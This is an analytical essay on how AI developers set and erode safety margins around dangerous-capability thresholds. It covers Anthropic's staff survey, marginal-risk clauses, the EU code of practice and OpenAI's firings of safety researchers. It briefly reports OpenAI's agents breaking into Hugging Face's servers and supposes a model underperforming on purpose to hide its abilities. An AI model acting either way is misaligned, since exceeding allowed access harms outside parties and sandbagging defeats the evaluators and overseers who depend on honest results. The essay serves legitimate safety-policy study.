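The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

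Eleven participants chose the most sceptical answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote an updated review to match the correction it expected from Anthropic, but METR (2026) asks readers to use the original review.

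METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had been strongly pressured. But contacting only the people with worrying answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. If any of the other eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, nobody would have found out. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since one table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

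The sample was also small. If 17% of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR also doubts that people can make such judgments accurately, because its randomised trials found that developers are poor at estimating how much AI affects their work.

METR also thought the question was too narrow. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without the models replacing every researcher.

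METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. The release decision seems to have been correct, but that doesn't make the survey adequate, just as a space shuttle's safe landing didn't make a burned O-ring acceptable.

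### Comparing a model with its rivals

In 2023 Anthropic judged how dangerous its models were by comparing them with search engines and textbooks, and it excluded other companies' models from the comparison. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it explained in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under the policy, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions in an emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly, but only after consulting governments and presenting its case publicly.

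Google's current framework makes comparison with other developers' models part of ordinary release decisions. When a model has reached a dangerous level for misuse, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will be released, what has gone wrong in the past, and what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept its security against theft if comparable models are equally secure. For AI research, Google still allows the security comparison but does not list rivals' abilities among its reasons for release.

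OpenAI's April 2025 policy has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risk has really changed and announcing the adjustment. Amazon defines its cyber threshold relative to what is already available. According to the table of company thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, it requires material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so a rival's release can raise the threshold without anyone at Amazon deciding to raise it.

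Anthropic's promises now depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

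The objection to these clauses is that they can make a growing risk look normal. Suppose the models already available create a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, and every new release adds a tenth to the existing risk. Each company can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference. After 24 releases, the risk is

1% × 1.1^24 ≈ 9.8%

Because each company compared its model with the latest one on the market, the figure rose from 1% to 9.8% in steps, an increase nobody would have accepted all at once. The baseline can move quickly, as cybercrime shows. According to the same paper, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent in early 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work of a spying campaign. A model that might have caused alarm in January would seem ordinary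 to a company that used November as its baseline.

Anthropic answers with its collective-action argument that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, so the total risk could be higher than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

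A marginal comparison can be the right way for one company to decide whether a pause would help, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable. If five companies have similar models, withdrawing any one of them would barely reduce a risk that withdrawing all five would greatly reduce. Anthropic's argument also depends on judgments in which the company has a stake, such as how much its safety research is worth and whether its releases make rivals hurry.

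Anthropic has some safeguards against abuse of the marginal-risk argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must analyse its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Google's summary of its criteria doesn't include a requirement for a separate analysis of this kind.

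Anthropic also didn't rely on the argument when it assessed automated research in February 2026. It claimed that the risk would be very low even if every developer had similar models and practices, and METR agreed. Anthropic's rewritten threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed baseline, such as what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, so new releases by rivals don't move it.

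GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. This is a good reason to prefer the new policy if Anthropic would have broken the old one, since governments might have relied on a pause that never came. But the new policy still leaves a smaller safety margin. The old promise might also have had some effect even if Anthropic was likely to break it, because publicly breaking a clear promise is much more embarrassing than using an exception.

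### Decisions on the cautious side

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. It said it needed more detailed study to assess the risk conclusively, and it chose not to read the uncertain result in its own favour. It had ruled out the need for level 4 safeguards on Opus 4 and for level 3 safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time.

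Anthropic also had practical reasons to apply the safeguards early. The closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side it is on, so acting early made releases simpler and let the company learn from using the safeguards. Because the safeguards were ready, the product could still go on sale. A company may find it much harder to treat an uncertain case as a crossed threshold when its safeguards don't exist yet and caution means a pause.

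Anthropic had also made the safeguards easier to achieve. On 14 May, it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by any sophisticated insider, whereas the policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was a trick that let many users get round the model's restrictions, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This may be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

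*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* also criticizes the company for treating Opus 4 as a level 3 model without first defining level 4, which it had promised in 2023 to do. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. But by then Anthropic had defined higher thresholds for weapons and AI research, and it tested Opus 4 against both.

Later that year, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report, which it asked METR to review, on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Its policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the AI research threshold, and Opus 4 had not. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to write sabotage reports for future frontier models because it knew they would be close to that threshold. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) describes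 the 53-page report on Opus 4.6 that followed. The evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold was poor, but Anthropic had already produced the kind of report that crossing it would have required.

Anthropic restricted access to its models more in 2026. For the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. That model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. In June the company released the next model of this class in two forms and reserved the less restricted one for trusted users. Anthropic wrote that such models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

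Anthropic also restricted the biological research that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would help with, although it judged both to be below the higher weapons threshold. For Fable 5.1, it chose "a wider safety margin" against hacking, knowing that its filters would block some harmless requests. In August, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also showed restraint that month by delaying Astra.

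The companies gave something up by making these decisions, which are strong evidence against the idea that a developer will always find a reason to go ahead. However, Anthropic states that its scaling policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. When restraint depends on a company's discretion, its actual margin can be wider than the written one, but outsiders can't count on the extra margin next time.

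A developer can hold back a model for commercial reasons as well as out of caution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic has developed a model more capable than Mythos 5 and has no plans to release it, but that alone doesn't show that the company is being cautious.

### Learning or rationalisation?

Four questions help show whether a company that changes a threshold has learned something or is making excuses. Did it make the change before it knew the model's score? Did it cite new evidence? Did outsiders review the change? Would it have made the same change if the model had scored comfortably below the threshold?

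| Decision | Before the result? | New evidence? | Outside review? | Same change after a comfortable score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow line", 2024 | No, but no model had crossed it | A better test of the same ability | Critics, after publication | Probably |
| Follow-up to the staff survey, February 2026 | No | Clarified answers | METR, after release | No, only worrying answers led to it |
| Entry-level research threshold replaced, February 2026 | No | A revised account of the danger | METR had reviewed the pilot report | Unclear |
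| Novel-weapons threshold reworded, May 2026 | No | Many models met the literal wording | Long-Term Benefit Trust consulted | Possibly |

None of these changes clearly came before the result, so the first question alone can't settle much. Companies learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it, and a rule against changing anything at that point would force them to keep bad tests. Instead, a late change should require better evidence and more outside scrutiny than an early one.

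The survey does worst. Anthropic had a reason to contact the five employees, but not to leave out the other 11. It could have passed the fourth question by asking all 16 what threshold they had in mind.

Anthropic replaced the entry-level research threshold two weeks after saying that it was getting hard to rule out. Despite the timing, the change was probably not an excuse to avoid the threshold. One of the new thresholds, which covers AI systems with the access and ability to sabotage important work, is similar in spirit, and Anthropic believes that several of its past models already meet it. If Anthropic had been looking for an excuse, it would probably not have chosen a threshold it believed it had already crossed. The change still loosened the policy, because it reduced what Anthropic had to do in response.

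The fourth question is the most useful, but it is also the hardest to answer because nobody can observe the result that didn't happen. Outsiders can still check whether a company is equally critical of results that suit it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade DNA manufacturers' screening. Mythos 5.1 had met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, a reassuring score. Anthropic was dropping the test because it doubted that the results showed whether the designs would work in reality. It had little to gain from dropping the test, so the decision looks like learning.

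The "inconclusive" manipulation result is harder to judge. Anthropic set it aside after seeing the score, though it must have known from the start that the targets were simulated. But a low score would still have been informative, since a model that can't persuade an easy audience probably can't persuade a hard one, so the company had a legitimate reason to treat high and low scores differently. Whether it was rationalising depends on what it does next. If it builds a harder test and specifies in advance what score would be worrying, it will have learned from the result. If it stops testing for manipulation, a model will have met a trigger without any consequence.

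Outside review is worth less when the company controls it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that Anthropic's disclosures were useful, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was wrong, because the August report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to publish.

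Anthropic's move towards marginal risk is stronger on timing than on evidence. Anthropic adopted the rules before it needed them, and said so, so they are unlikely to be an excuse for a particular result. The rules will face a harder test when one of Anthropic's models is clearly dangerous in absolute terms and a rival has one just like it.

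## How can the margin be protected?

A company first has to decide how large a margin it needs, because good rules can't protect one that was too small from the start.

### Sixty times or eleven?

Suppose a company measures its evaluation margin in effective compute. It expects its model to grow by a factor of 4 before the next test. Weak elicitation may have hidden a factor of 3, and better tools and fine-tuning may later add a factor of 5. If all of this happens, the company needs a margin of

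4 × 3 × 5 = 60 times

A planner who pools schedule buffers would arrive at a much smaller number. She would treat the three factors as independent errors and combine them on a logarithmic scale, using the same square-root rule as for delays:

exp √((ln 4)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 11 times

If danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, the larger margin puts the trigger at 10 units and the smaller one at about 55.

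The square-root rule works for schedules because some tasks finish early and offset others that finish late. Evaluation errors mostly run in one direction, towards underestimating what a model can do or will soon be able to do. Companies train their models to make them more capable, weak elicitation underestimates abilities much more often than it overestimates them, and developers abandon tools that make a model worse. Capability growth and weak elicitation alone could use up a factor of 12, which is more than the pooled margin.

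Pooling can still save a little. Suppose the elicitation gap is typically a factor of 2 and only occasionally 3, while later enhancements typically add a factor of 3 and occasionally 5. With fourfold growth, the typical total is 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Only the variation around that total can offset itself, so the margin should be

24 × exp √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.67)²) ≈ 46 times

Herroelen and Leus similarly recommended starting schedules from average durations. Even 46 may be too low, because it holds only if the gaps are independent. If models whose capabilities are hard to elicit also gain most from later tools, the figure moves back towards 60.

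At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, a 60-times margin equals about 14 months of progress. When a model reaches the trigger, the company has to start preparing safeguards, but it doesn't have to stop for 14 months. If the safeguards take six months to build, they will be ready well before the model becomes dangerous. The drawback is more false alarms, in which the company builds safeguards for a danger that is further away than it thought.

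It is often easier to reduce what the margin has to cover. If the company tests after every doubling of effective compute, and a second team halves the factor for what the first team missed, to 1.5, the margin falls to 2 × 1.5 × 5 = 15 times. This revision is based on evidence if the company has measured the second team's improvement. The factor of 5 is harder to reduce, but a company that runs the model on its own computers and hasn't released the weights can retest it when new tools appear and restrict access if necessary.

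A fixed number is also easy to game. If a company estimates its elicitation gap at 2 instead of 3, the required margin falls from 60 to 40, and outsiders will struggle to prove the estimate wrong. They need to see the reasons for each factor as well as the total.

### Testing for the easiest attack

A company can also gain a margin without calculating it, by testing for something much easier than the harm it fears. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to hacking. It shows how a developer could argue that a model, even without safeguards, is not capable enough to add unacceptable risk.

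The developer begins with the least sophisticated attacks that could do harm. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses practical tasks that require the same skills, and shows evidence that success on them predicts success in real attacks. If the model can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, it probably can't help with harder attacks either.

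Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to list "defeaters", the reasons the argument might be wrong. They describe the acceptable level of risk in words because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably. They accept that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A developer can't test for kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so it would have to watch for them after release and have a written procedure for revising its argument.

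The method assumes that a model which fails at easy attacks will fail at hard ones. That is usually true of people, but a model may be superhuman at one step of an attack and hopeless at another. The method also stops working once a model passes the easy tests. A company with a model like Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can't claim that its model is unable to hack. The method may still be useful for other dangers, but Goemans and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept, and it has no record of preventing mistakes.

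### A published account of the margin

Managers who use critical chain compare how much of the buffer they have used with how much work they have finished. An AI company could keep and publish a similar record of its evaluation margin, showing the starting size, how much each known gap has used, how much remains, and who approved each use.

The hypothetical account below covers the most capable model that the trigger would let through. In it, danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, and the original trigger is set at 10.

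| Entry | Allowance | Used so far | Margin left | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | – | – | 60× | Board |
| Training since the last test | 4× | 2× | 30× | Within the plan |
| Gap found by a second elicitation team | 3× | 2.5× | 12× | Within the plan |
| New tools from outside developers | 5× | 1.5× | 8× | Within the plan |
| Trigger raised from 10 to 15 units | None | 1.5× | 5.3× | Head of product, before a launch |

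The training, the elicitation gap and the new tools used the margin as intended. The change to the trigger was erosion, because the company had no new evidence and the person who approved the change had a product to launch. Without the account, an outsider would know only that the model was below the trigger.

The company also has to compare the remaining margin with the time it needs to build safeguards. At 35-fold growth a year, an 8-fold margin lasts about seven months and a 5.3-fold margin lasts less than six. If safeguards take six months to build, raising the trigger made an adequate margin too small. The company could borrow critical chain's two warning levels, making a plan when nine months remain and stopping training when six remain.

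Nobody can measure every entry in the account. The figure of 600 units is a guess about when a model becomes dangerous, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer partly because it couldn't reliably convert test results into effective compute. The second elicitation team can only report the gap it found, and a model that underperforms on purpose could use up the whole margin without any entry appearing. The account therefore gives only an upper limit on the remaining margin.

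Two teams working separately can estimate how many score-raising techniques they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 techniques, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's techniques. If it also found 40% of all the techniques that exist, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total, of which the teams have found 14 and missed 6. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some techniques are hard for everyone to find.

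Publishing every detail could help attackers, who could follow a list of successful elicitation techniques. A company could instead send the full account to a regulator and publish only the size and approval of each entry. The evidence for tracking comes from project schedules. In Tukel and Rom's simulations, managers finished closer to plan when they responded to delays. Those managers could see how late a task was, whereas an AI company has to estimate most of its entries.

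### What the European code requires

The European Commission's code of practice already requires some of the information such an account would contain. A company that signs the code must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

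These forecasts can help to set the margin, because Measure 4.1 of the code requires the margin to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If a company has repeatedly expected to reach the next tier in twelve months and got there in six, it should roughly double the notice it allows. But the measure only requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and doesn't specify a size, so a company could try to justify either 11 times or 60 times.

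Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. It might restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model from sale, and would then have to assess the risk again.

Under Measure 7.2, the company must report the details of its margin to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report also covers how the testers elicited the model's capabilities and what resources they had. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

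To address weak elicitation, Appendix 3.2 of the code calls for testers to use the best available methods and match what realistic attackers could do. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far more than the week OpenAI gave GPT-4o. If a dangerous ability takes 14 days on average to find, testing for four weeks instead of one would raise the chance of finding it from 39% to 86%. The 20 days are only a guide, so companies that can test faster with more computers may take less time. But testers could also come to treat 20 days as standard and use all of them whether or not they need to, as Parkinson's law predicts.

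A company normally updates its report on its most capable models every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Companies also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, which should reduce the capability growth that the margin has to cover between full assessments.

The code also has weaknesses, starting with the fact that the company chooses its own tiers. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, which makes it harder to write a threshold around a late test result, but the code sets no such deadline for later updates. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office doesn't have to approve the margin first. A nuclear plant, by contrast, needed a licence amendment before it could use a smaller margin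 to raise its power.

The code also applies a form of marginal risk reasoning, exempting a company from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But one careless release can remove a security duty for many other models.

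### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the law behind the code. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

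The Commission became more forceful after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

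These steps make the code harder to ignore, but none of them is a public ruling on whether a company's safety margin was big enough. So companies can't yet tell from them what size of margin the AI Office will accept.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office enforces rules that still depend partly on companies' own definitions. A company chooses what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, but it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without forcing every company to choose the same way. However, a company could still disclose a bad choice and stick to it.

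California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a margin below those thresholds.

### When nobody can rule out danger

A company could treat a threshold as crossed unless it can show that its model is below it, as Anthropic roughly did with Claude Opus 4. Weak elicitation then counts against the company instead of in its favour.

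Whether the rule is worth following depends on what caution costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm it would then cause without safeguards, and C the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. The company should apply them if

p × H > C

If the harm would cost $10 billion and safeguards cost $20 million, the safeguards are worth applying at any probability of harm above 0.2%. If the only available precaution is to hold back a product worth $2 billion, the probability has to exceed 20%. Companies should therefore build safeguards before their test results become ambiguous, so that a cheap precaution is available when they do.

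As models improve, it gets harder to rule out dangerous capabilities, so a strict burden of proof will produce more false alarms, and safeguards will block some legitimate researchers for no benefit. It can also lead companies to try to loosen the threshold instead of the test, so the procedure for changing the threshold needs to be equally strict.

Earlier tripwires give a company more time before a model reaches the threshold and show how fast it is approaching. Google's Tracked Capability Levels work a little like this, with lighter precautions at a lower level of danger. But more tripwires mean more false alarms, and each tripwire gives developers another fixed number to aim just below. Outside testers could make aiming harder by choosing some of the tasks after training has finished. That would make results somewhat harder to compare between models, and hastily chosen tasks might be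 worse tests.

The evidence for both approaches is limited. The release of Opus 4 shows that a company can accept the burden of proof and still sell its product, but not that the safeguards prevented harm, since nobody established that the model needed them.

### Who should approve a smaller margin?

Separate approval has a longer record than the other protections. It was one of the main differences between the US Navy's submarine programme and NASA's shuttle programme. The Navy's success may also have other causes, but the comparison suggests that it is risky to let a head of product raise a trigger alone.

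The European code partly provides this separation. A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by making senior research or product managers responsible for managing the risks they create, and having another executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor that work. This executive must not also run research or product development. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process.

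Measure 8.1 doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto, so a company could follow it and still let the head of product make the final decision. The AI Office may need to explain what it expects. A European Commission report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), finds that Measure 8.1 needs more clarification than the other measures on responsibility. The report offers a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

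A stronger rule would require the chief risk officer and a board committee to approve any change that reduces the margin, and to record the evidence for it. Changes that increase the margin would need only ordinary approval. The rule would slow sensible revisions, especially when a test turns out to be broken shortly before a launch. The company could reduce the delay by naming a substitute test in advance. The approvers would also need their own budget and technical staff, or they would have to rely on the team whose work they were checking.

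### Bringing in outsiders

Outside evaluators can look for abilities that a company's own testers missed. Under the code, companies should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, except models about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. That access covers the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the model produces. A company may not punish evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

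This access comes after a model is on the market, so it can limit how long a mistake lasts but won't prevent it. Evaluators who work inside the company could object earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators whose access is similar to an employee's. He wants legislation to require this of every frontier company. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

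Embedded evaluators may come to share their hosts' assumptions, and a company that can choose or dismiss them has some influence over what they report. Their access also creates another way for secrets to leak. Government licensing and fixed terms would help keep evaluators independent, but there may not be enough qualified people to cover every company.

Reviewing a finished risk report requires less access. METR's review of Anthropic's February report is evidence that this can work, because it exposed an error in how the company reported its staff survey. But METR published the review after the release. To protect the margin, a reviewer would need to see the evidence before the decision, and the company would have to answer serious objections before proceeding.

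### What OpenAI's dismissals can show

A company's staff often know about a weak test before outsiders do. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

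The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describes three different cases. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and according to the letter, the company was still developing its policies during the investigation. Korbak later wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with it.

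Balesni was working with other companies to preserve developers' ability to monitor their models. The letter says he had senior support and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had needed access to an executive's email for recruiting, and still had it after asking the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.

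Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The letter doesn't address this. Disappearing messages make it harder to check what the researchers shared, but they don't show that it was confidential. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

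Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the firings were justified. A company has good reasons to protect secrets, including details that would help someone steal a model. The case shows that people who check a company's safety work can lose their jobs in a dispute over rules the company writes and interprets. This dispute isn't about a capability threshold, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI fired anyone for defending an evaluation margin. The researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, which could happen even if the firings were justified.

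An earlier warning is more relevant to the margin. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The same day, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI knew by then what to look for, but the replay suggests that better monitoring could have helped. If the Times report is right, the employees noticed the problem but lacked the power to make the company fix it.

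The European code lists protection from retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but its wording covers information that staff give to "competent authorities". It doesn't clearly protect an employee who talks to METR or another private evaluator. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel. Companies could also write down in advance what staff may share with each outside evaluator, as the three researchers recommend. This would reduce flexibility in an emergency, but it would protect the company's secrets and the employees who follow the rules.

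### Delays and waiting periods

Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security around its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it then met, according to the part of Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. This is the opposite of erosion, since the company made its requirements stricter even though doing so delayed training.

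The delay may add very little to the margin between Anthropic's models and dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone those capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run can start with better methods. At 35-fold annual growth, six weeks without any progress would prevent growth by a factor of about 1.5, while a postponement of two or three days prevents growth of 2% to 3%.

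The six weeks can still be useful if Anthropic uses them to build security that would otherwise have been late, because it then needs less notice from its trigger. The benefit depends on what its engineers finish, which a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure.

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend it. The wait would give people time to examine a new model before it speeds up the development of its successor.

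In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how the waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives. Their estimates appear beside Lifland's, which cover earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
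|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates come from the same forecasting project's modelling, so they aren't independent. They are also very uncertain. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

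Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Fourteen days contain only ten business days, half of what the European code suggests for most tests, so a model could start work on its successor before testers had finished evaluating it. A 60-day wait contains about 43 business days, enough to run those tests and leave some time to act on the results. But a fixed wait could delay useful work on a model that testers had quickly found harmless, and companies might argue over which models advance the frontier enough to require a wait.

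### Rivals who keep no margin

A careful company may lose customers and influence to one that ignores the danger. Amodei calls even six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company with a 60-times margin hasn't built its safeguards by the time it needs them, it could lose its whole lead while waiting for them.

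Rules that apply to every competitor reduce this disadvantage. The EU's law covers all providers of the most advanced models on its market. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power, but expects disputed decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than set rules based on capability thresholds. A computing limit doesn't depend on how well testers can draw out a model's capabilities. But computing power is less closely related to danger than capabilities are, and better algorithms can get more out of the same computers.

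National rules don't solve the problem of foreign rivals. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If he is right, no single company can keep a wide enough margin for long enough, however well it protects its own triggers.

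AI companies sometimes copy their rivals' safety practices. Amodei argues that they do so when recruits and customers reward it, though his evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. In September, after Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Such access is much easier to copy than a long delay. But OpenAI has also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to maintain the pause until independent oversight is in place.
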